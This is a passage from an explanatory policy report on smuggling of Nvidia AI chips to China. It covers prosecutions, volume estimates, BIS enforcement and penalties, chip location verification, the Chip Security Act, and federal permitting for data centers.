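Prosecutors charged two other men. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly had workers in American warehouses relabel Nvidia chips under an invented brand. Buyers acting for the network had claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that didn't need a license. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Gong faces up to 10 years in prison if convicted, and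 Yuan up to 20.

This route is hard for BIS to watch because it starts with a domestic sale. A distributor that sells chips to a company in Houston isn't exporting anything, so it needs no license and files no export report.

On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China points out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. Allowing these sales is legally consistent with prosecuting smugglers, because BIS reviews the buyers of licensed chips. But prosecutors may find it harder to persuade a judge that an H200 in China is a grave threat to national security.

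Some of the other cases are much smaller. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in a case involving 400 A100s that had reached China and a smaller number of newer chips that had not.

### The diverted servers

The largest case so far began in March 2026 with charges against three men connected to the server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro was not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, Reuters).

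In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly gave Super Micro's compliance staff false documents naming the buyer as the end user.

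When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed it nonworking replicas because the real servers were already in China. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of replicas in all and later reused some to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. BIS recommends site visits as a safeguard, but they do little good if inspectors only count boxes and read labels. Switching the machines on would make replicas much easier to detect.

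In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of data centers in other countries after the sites passed inspection. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "farfetched", but prosecutors described a similar scheme three months later.

The indictment alleges that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The number of replicas suggests that much of the rest went too, but prosecutors haven't put a figure on it. Press reports often say that the men smuggled the full $2.5 billion. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 50,000. On those assumptions, this one group moved more chips in about three weeks than Hsu's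 network handled in eight months.

*DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Sun signed a plea agreement in September 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is still at large. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Megaspeed

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. Before November 2026, Megaspeed could legally rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, so the question is whether the chips themselves went to China, not whether Megaspeed had Chinese customers.

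#### What officials suspect

The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (November 17, 2026) gives the government's timeline of the investigation. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead.

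For more than a year, the public knew of suspicions but no charges. Then, on December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, to the case against Liaw and Chang. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the men conspired to divert servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Shao allegedly paid for servers and arranged their shipment. Prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers have ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies makes parts for missile and radar systems. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the Justice Department considers him a fugitive.

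The new indictment alleges that Megaspeed got around Super Micro's own controls. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers in Megaspeed's place. At eight chips each, the servers would hold more than 8,000 chips. Farrell reports that some of the chips were Blackwells.

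Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant. The indictment refers to an "Owner-1" whose career matches hers, and Farrell reports that federal prosecutors are investigating her alleged involvement. Some US officials believe she had connections to Chinese intelligence, but nobody has charged her with anything. No court has tested the allegations about Megaspeed.

#### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

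Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, about a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia did this because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. In December 2026, he told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and he promised to find out whether it had. These statements are compatible, but Megaspeed's refusal makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, because Nvidia wouldn't be expected to detect missing chips in boxes it couldn't inspect.

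Jensen Huang has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The affair is relevant to the inquiry because it could have influenced how Nvidia treated a major customer. Oreskovic notes that the new charges don't accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. After the charges, Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government.

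#### What House Democrats have asked

Lawmakers also want to know how the government handled the case. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) covers a New York Times report based largely on unnamed officials, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes the same report. The officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

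House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records of Nvidia's contacts with officials, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). They wanted answers by December 1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Democrats also asked whether the department had halted the Megaspeed inquiry or handed it over. In their joint statement, the two departments confirmed the handover but didn't mention any contact from Nvidia's lawyer.

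A suspect's supplier can have good reasons to call investigators, such as asking what records they need. A gap between investigations would matter more than a call, because if Commerce agents stopped work in August 2025 and the Justice Department didn't start until months later, Megaspeed would have had time to move chips or destroy records.

A Republican senator has asked for the letters that Commerce sent to Nvidia. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) explains that these would show what the government had told the company. They could weaken Nvidia's claim that it didn't know, because BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

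### Estimates of the total

By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. These cases give only a minimum for the size of the trade, since they cover only the people the government has caught. To estimate the whole trade, researchers have to make assumptions about the undetected part.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relied mainly on public evidence, such as press reports about individual sellers and deals, which may have missed much of the smuggling. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after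 the April 2025 restrictions on the H20.

In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues gave a far higher total, writing that SemiAnalysis's data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. They compare the number of chips leaving the countries that make them with the number that data centers outside China report having. The first number is consistently larger, and they infer that many of the missing chips are in China.

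The table converts these figures into chips, assuming $50,000 per chip (including its share of the server) and 1.3 kilowatts of power for each.

| Evidence | What it measures | Amount | Roughly, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 indictment | Servers diverted in about three weeks of 2025 | At least $510 million | 10,000 |
| Financial Times | Sales in three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 20,000 |
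| Center for a New American Security | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 140,000 (central estimate) |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 1.1 million |

Blackwell chips use more power than H200s, so the last figure could be several hundred thousand lower. Even so, smuggling at the think tank's central estimate for 2024 would take almost eight years to reach 1.1 million. Either smuggling grew very quickly after 2024, or it was already near the top of the think tank's range, or SemiAnalysis's figure is too high.

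The estimate could be too high because data center operators have no general duty to report how many chips they own, and some keep the number secret. Chips can also sit in warehouses for months while a building waits for power. Both unreported and stored chips would look like missing chips. Some restricted chips are also in China legally. Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s lawfully until November 2023, and the 600,000 licensed H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would need almost 800 megawatts. A count that included these legal chips would greatly overstate smuggling.

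SemiAnalysis also uses private sources, which outsiders can't check. The evidence it has published comes from trade statistics.

### The argument from trade statistics

The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. According to Nanos and colleagues, the figures differ because Taiwan records the country to which a factory ships its goods, while China records the country where they were made. If a Taiwanese factory ships $10 million of servers to Malaysia and the buyer sends them on to Shenzhen, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

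Diversion through Malaysia would produce this pattern, but so would a great deal of legal trade. The customs code covers ordinary servers, which Chinese companies can buy freely, often through distributors in other countries. A licensed H200 that enters China in a server made in Taiwan also adds to the mismatch, because the chip has to go to the United States for testing first. The ratio itself is not very informative, because even a modest indirect trade will produce a huge multiple if Taiwan ships few servers to China directly.

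The prices are better evidence. The servers linked to Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an eight-chip AI server. Ordinary servers usually cost a small fraction of that and should pull the average down. The average also rose sharply in 2026, to more than the average for servers Taiwan ships to the United States.

A high price per unit can have innocent explanations. If customs officials count a full rack as one unit, 40 ordinary servers at $10,000 each look the same as one AI server. An expensive server that arrives in Malaysia may also have stayed there, since many Malaysian data centers use AI servers. The price has to be read together with Chinese records showing that the machines arrived in China.

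Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese customs records because a Chinese importer doesn't necessarily break Chinese law by declaring goods whose export American law forbids. Beijing's limits on H200 imports, however, now give some importers a reason to hide them. The official figures would also be too low if smugglers described AI chips as ordinary computer parts, as Hsu's network did when shipping from the United States.

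Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the public statistics for 2026. At $50,000 a chip, that is about 220,000 chips, which would use about 290 megawatts. The public data therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and from routes these statistics miss. Nanos and colleagues believe reexports from the United States are the largest source.

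The statistics make it very likely that AI servers worth billions of dollars reached China through Southeast Asia in 2026, but they don't support a precise total.

### How much of China's computing power is smuggled

Nobody outside the Chinese government, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how many AI chips China has. The number of smuggled chips is also uncertain, so any estimate of the percentage that were smuggled is uncertain too.

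Analysts believe that Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s in 2024, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. If smugglers brought in 140,000 chips as fast as the H100 that year, those chips had a combined TPP of about 2.2 billion, nearly as much as all the H20s. With 10,000 smuggled chips, the figure would be about 7% of the H20 total, and with 300,000 it would be about twice that total. Smuggling in 2024 could therefore have been anything from a minor supplement to China's best source of new computing power.

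If SemiAnalysis's figure is right and most of the chips are smuggled, China would have almost twice as many smuggled chips as the number of 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. Most of the smuggled chips would also be faster than the 910C.

There is little public evidence about whether smuggled chips end up in large clusters that can train leading models or in scattered servers that mostly run models already trained. Most of the court cases cover the chips' route only as far as the border. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building data centers from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it supports only authorized products. But Reuters found that year that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that some repaired hundreds a month.

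The remote access rule could make smuggling more attractive by restricting large chip rentals abroad, which were a legal and much less risky alternative. Operators that lose their Chinese tenants could also sell thousands of used servers just as demand for smuggled ones rises. The rule also makes it harder to send new chips to Southeast Asia, but that doesn't stop smugglers from shipping chips directly from the United States.

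## How violations are investigated and punished

The defendants in the chip-smuggling cases face prison. Companies that break the export rules usually settle with BIS, pay a fine and continue to trade. BIS investigates both kinds of case, as David Peters, the head of its enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026).

### From a tip to a case

Competitors and employees send BIS tips through an online portal and a telephone hotline. Some companies report their own violations. Agents also find leads in export filings, license applications and banks' reports of suspicious payments.

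Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, carry out BIS's checks on foreign buyers. They need the host government's cooperation, and in China the commerce ministry has to arrange each visit. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which takes away license exceptions. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List.

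Once agents open a case, they can subpoena records and witnesses, seize goods that are about to leave the country illegally, and make arrests. BIS can stop the trade before the case ends. It can tell a company in an "is-informed" letter that sales to a particular customer now need a license, or it can issue a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days and is renewable. A denial order bars a company from taking part in any export under the EAR and bars everyone else from supplying it with goods the EAR cover.

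When the evidence is strong enough for a civil case, BIS sends the company a proposed charging letter that lists the violations. Most companies settle at that point, and those that refuse get a hearing before an administrative law judge. If agents find signs of a willful violation, BIS refers the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

### The maximum penalties

A criminal violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

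The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS raised the fixed amount to $374,474 in January 2025 to account for inflation. Ten illegal shipments of parts worth $10,000 each could cost a company about $3.7 million, and one illegal shipment of servers worth $40 million could cost it $80 million. BIS doesn't have to prove intent in most civil cases.

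### What companies have paid

| Company | Conduct | Value of the goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% |
| Applied Materials | Sent chipmaking machines to SMIC through South Korea | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch | Shipped sensors and car software to Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
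| Exyte | Distributors for its Chinese subsidiary supplied SMIC with ordinary goods | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |

The details of the first three cases come from *News and Updates*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Cadence, which settled in July 2025, admitted 56 violations for sales to the National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2020. The university bought under an alias, but Cadence had installed equipment on its campus. Cadence eventually froze the account, then agreed to transfer the contracts and tools to Phytium, a company linked to the university. BIS counted that as two more violations, so selling a product and later transferring it can be separate violations. Cadence also agreed to forfeit $45 million to the Justice Department.

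Applied Materials had been selling SMIC ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In September 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company by letter that it needed a license to continue. The company applied for licenses, but it also sped up a plan to ship partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, finish them there and send them on to SMIC. Its trade staff believed that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign goods. That theory, "substantial transformation", comes from customs law and does not appear in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

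BIS charged Applied Materials with one violation for each of the 54 machines it sent to SMIC and one for each of two attempted shipments. It counted each attempt at its full value of $3.9 million. The penalty was twice the total value of these transactions, the most the law allows, although BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules. The misunderstanding may have helped the company avoid criminal charges, because it would have made willfulness hard to prove. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026).

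The fine was about 1% of Applied Materials' 2022 revenue. According to BIS, losing all of SMIC's business would have cost the company more than $1 billion a year. The three-year denial order that BIS suspended as part of the settlement is a greater threat, because Applied Materials earned about 90% of its revenue abroad. BIS can activate the order if the company misses a payment or fails to complete two audits.

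Only Bosch and Exyte got credit for reporting themselves. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, the starting point for the fine in an ordinary case is up to the full value of the transaction, or up to half if the company discloses the violation. In an egregious case, it is up to the legal maximum, or half of that with disclosure. Bosch paid exactly half the value of its shipments, about a quarter of the maximum. Exyte paid slightly more than half. Troutman Pepper Locke cites the Exyte case as a reminder that self-disclosure doesn't always spare a company a fine, even when the goods are not on the control list.

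Disclosing a violation roughly halves the fine, so a company that considers only fines gains by reporting if it thinks BIS is more likely than not to find out anyway. Fear of prosecution or a denial order should make companies more willing to report, and BIS may treat a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating factor. The incentive to report still depends heavily on how likely BIS is to catch the violation.

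The penalty totals that officials cite don't measure that likelihood, because one large case can determine the total for a year. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) reported that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase is less dramatic compared with 2023, when the hard-drive maker Seagate alone paid $300 million, still the record according to Supply Chain Dive. None of the four settlements in the table involved finished AI chips.

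Investigations are also slow. BIS generally has five years to bring a case, and Applied Materials settled in February 2026, just under five years after its first shipment through South Korea. Peters supports extending the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

### Staff and budget

Kessler told the committee that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked Congress to more than double the enforcement budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

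| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole bureau | about $235 million | $450 million |

The last row uses the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, which shows that the House bill would provide the full $450 million. Congress was less generous the year before, when the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $303 million in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

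Even so, BIS has grown. It had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted 247 enforcement staff before the latest growth, with offices in 12 American cities.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that fines would cover the cost of new agents (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). The Applied Materials penalty alone would cover the nearly $152 million that Commerce wanted for 290 agents and 23 support specialists. But large fines come from large companies with money in the United States, and an agent who spends two years investigating a shell company in Malaysia may stop a serious diversion without collecting any money.

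The licensing staff would grow much less. Kessler's request for licensing included 38 new positions, for engineers and technical experts who would mostly support enforcement. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS amid staff departures and turmoil, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Companies were still complaining a year later. In a US-China Business Council survey, 82% of firms with delayed products said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). The council's members want to sell to China and would benefit from faster approvals, but Reuters' account supports their complaint about delays.

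GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, urged better workforce planning and information sharing. In November 2026, former Commerce officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, and alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

The remote access rule adds a great deal of work. BIS now has to:

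- review applications for AI chips going to five more countries
- process monthly reports on the chips that American companies receive there
- decide by February 17 which existing data centers may keep serving Chinese tenants
- watch for large unlicensed rentals anywhere outside the United States

The 25 officials abroad could make about 1,250 visits a year if each inspected one data center a week and did nothing else, but they also have to check on aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else under the EAR. Most of the proposed new staff couldn't help before the February deadline even if Congress paid for them at once, because BIS has to hire and train them first. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has published no country-by-country evidence of diversion. Without that evidence, it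 will be hard to tell whether the new requirements reduce diversion.

BIS can make up for some of this by getting companies to police themselves, but companies need to understand the rules first. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) likewise describes a department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry. A large chipmaker can hire lawyers to explain the rules more easily than a small server distributor can.

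### Why these cases are hard to prove

To prove a violation of section 744.24, BIS has to show that the company knew its chips would provide a restricted customer with computing power above the limit. The best evidence of knowledge is usually inside the company, as it was at Cadence. If a Malaysian operator rents chips to a reseller and has a written assurance that no Chinese company will use them, BIS needs emails or witnesses to show that the operator knew the assurance was false, and most of that evidence will be abroad.

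The license requirement for the five added countries avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the seller knew about the tenant. That may be its most useful feature for investigators.

Tracing an ultimate parent is difficult when a company in Singapore belongs to a British Virgin Islands holding company that doesn't publish its owners. Beijing has made it harder by telling Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions. A lawyer Kharon interviewed in May 2026 expected some Chinese companies to keep answering questions to please American and European suppliers, but thought getting answers would be harder from then on.

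Nobody can see from outside who is using a data center. Satellite images show its size and cooling equipment, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. An inspector could find every server in place even if a company in Shenzhen were using them all remotely. The operator's contracts, payments and access logs would show who the customers are, so BIS probably has to obtain those as a condition of a license or with the help of local authorities.

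Even a proven violation may be hard to punish. BIS can't easily collect a fine from an operator with no assets in the United States, and prosecutors can't try a defendant who stays in a country that won't extradite. Two of the men charged in the Super Micro case are beyond the reach of US prosecutors for now. BIS can still cut off an operator's future supply of chips, but that threat does little to deter a shell company.

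Cooperative governments can do more, and BIS rewards them. In July 2026, BIS announced that it would move the United Arab Emirates from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to the trusted group A:5, partly because of the country's commitment to preventing diversion. It also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a license.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip could report its own location, but a smuggler could make it report a false one. A better method relies on the speed of light:

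1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 150 × *t* kilometers away.

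Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometers of the server, so it can't be in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, or at least 26 through optical fiber, where light is about a third slower.

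A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. Leaving a decoy computer in Johor doesn't help, because the decoy lacks the secret key and would have to forward the request to the real chip in Shenzhen. The main way to cheat is to extract the key from the chip, which is difficult if the hardware is well designed.

A slow reply proves little, since network congestion might have caused it. Chips in storage or disconnected from the internet don't reply. BIS would have to treat slow or missing replies as reasons to investigate, and some investigations would find nothing wrong. The method also needs nearby servers and very fast replies in places such as northern Vietnam, where a data center can be within 150 kilometers of China.

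Location checks would do much more against smuggling than against illegal rentals, because a chip in Johor would pass the check even if its user were in Beijing.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. It is one of the three chip bills in the annual defense bill and is not yet law. As drafted, the act would allow inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

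A company willing to smuggle chips will also sign a false attestation, and prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case prepared replica servers for inspectors. If Commerce accepts attestations alone, the law will add little to the written assurances that sellers already collect.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches or back doors into chips would give hackers weaknesses to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over the H20 with a similar complaint, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

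Supporters reply that a location check doesn't need a kill switch or access to the customer's data. The check shows the server only that a certain chip answered and how quickly. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet the requirements, though it "never put anything in writing" (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in.

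Three security companies backed the bill in a June letter to congressional leaders, arguing that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. They acknowledged that they develop verification technology and would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

Nvidia's own software is good evidence that location checks are feasible. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because checking chips is much easier when their owners agree to it than when they are trying to cheat. The Chinese objection also matters commercially, since buyers in other countries may dislike chips that report to an American server. The checks seem worth that risk for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, provided that Congress limits the function to location and lets outside experts examine it.

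### Oversight in November and December 2026

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) describes the remote access rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed. Senators had already urged Commerce in a letter on November 12 to address remote access, smuggling and the US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes. House Democrats requested records on the Megaspeed inquiry later that month.

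According to EconoTimes, Trump said at a White House briefing on November 20 that the government was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because, he said, they would all end up in Chinese hands. He promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his officials. The rule that took effect the day before contains no such ban and exempts American companies from the new license requirement in five countries. Companies and foreign governments had no way to tell whether a stricter policy was coming.

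Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly backed the chip bills on December 3, the day Huang testified before the committee (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Senator Jim Banks called the hearing the most bipartisan he had taken part in and said it had made the case for passing the bills immediately, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A Reagan Institute survey published the same day found that 57% of Americans favored strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

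### Whether trade talks have delayed enforcement

Critics accuse the administration of being lenient with China to protect trade negotiations. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough new controls on China during the talks. That same month, as part of a deal over rare earths, BIS lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. It later suspended the Affiliates Rule under the trade truce.

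The administration responds that enforcement is stronger than ever, and in his testimony Kessler cited the larger fines and the indictment over the diverted servers. According to Kharon, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after a May 2026 Trump–Xi summit that the two sides had held no new discussions of chip export controls. BIS also issued the remote access rule less than two months before the truce was due to expire, and Beijing denounced it as "economic coercion".

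The critics are largely right about new restrictions, because the government traded some of them away. The evidence that talks have delayed investigations of existing violations is much weaker, since BIS fined Applied Materials and prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges during the truce. The former officials' allegations of inaction on smuggling are serious, but inaction could also result from poor management or a lack of staff. The records that House Democrats requested could help show which explanation is right.

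## Faster federal permits for data centers

A company that builds a data center on private land usually needs approval from a city or county, state regulators and a power company. It needs few federal permits and sometimes none. Federal law mainly matters if the project:

- fills a federally protected stream or wetland
- emits a lot of air pollution, for example from gas turbines
- could harm a protected species
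- uses federal money or federal land

An Amazon-backed data center near Canton, Ohio, needed only one federal permit, for work in protected waters. The government issued it in August 2025 without asking for public comment, according to *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026). A presidential order can speed up a federal permit like this one, but it can't change local zoning or overrule state decisions.

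### The Biden order that Trump revoked

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites to lease for very large AI data centers. Companies were supposed to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) sets out the many conditions the leases would have carried. A company had to secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, so it couldn't offset gas power used at night with extra solar power at noon. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar power counted as clean, as did gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

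The labor conditions were looser. When choosing among applicants, officials were to consider plans to pay prevailing wages, hire apprentices and sign project labor agreements, which are union contracts that set the terms of work before construction starts.

The permitting order of July 23, 2025, revoked Biden's order and dropped these conditions.

| | Executive Order 14141 | Permitting order |
|---|---|---|
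| Main method | Leases of federal sites | Faster permits, financial support and federal land |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | Supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power |
| Labor | Wages, apprentices and union agreements count in choosing companies | No conditions |
| Grid costs | The company pays for the power lines its site needs | No conditions |
| AI safety | The company must work with the government on testing models | No conditions |

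Biden's conditions covered only leased federal sites, so a company building on private land in Texas could ignore them. They were also hard to meet by the 2027 deadline, which left less than three years to build new clean plants that run day and night, something few companies could have done. The permitting order makes fast construction easier, but it leads to more pollution if companies choose gas or coal.

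### Which projects qualify

The permitting order directs most of its help to "Qualifying Projects". As the White House defines it, a data center project must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for training or running AI models, simulation or making synthetic data. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for roughly 77,000 H200s. A data center project, or a project that supports one, qualifies if it meets any of these tests:

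- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

A data center must use over 100 megawatts to count as a "Data Center Project" under the order. An 80-megawatt AI data center doesn't qualify even if it costs $3 billion, and apparently a designation wouldn't change that. The Compute Law Blog's description of the order, as a fast lane for data centers that use over 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million, is therefore too broad. Because any data center that fits the definition also passes the 100-megawatt test, the other three tests make a difference only for supporting projects.

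Those include power lines, gas pipelines, substations and power plants that mainly serve a data center. They also include factories that make chips, networking equipment or turbines, so a $600 million transformer factory would qualify even if it used little electricity. The order doesn't name wind or solar farms. Its general category for other power sources covers only "dispatchable baseload" plants, which can run whenever customers need them.

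A Qualifying Project still needs all its permits. The order also says it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue an agency for being slow to carry it out.

### Federal money and environmental review

The order directs the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support Qualifying Projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. It sets no amount or deadline. Only Congress can provide new money or create a tax break, but agencies can use existing programs. In November 2025, the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

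Federal support can bring a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major federal action", such as issuing a permit or funding construction. An agency can still approve a harmful project, but the study can take years. An environmental impact statement is the longest review, and an environmental assessment is shorter. An agency can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a category of actions that normally have no significant environmental effect.

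#### Exclusions

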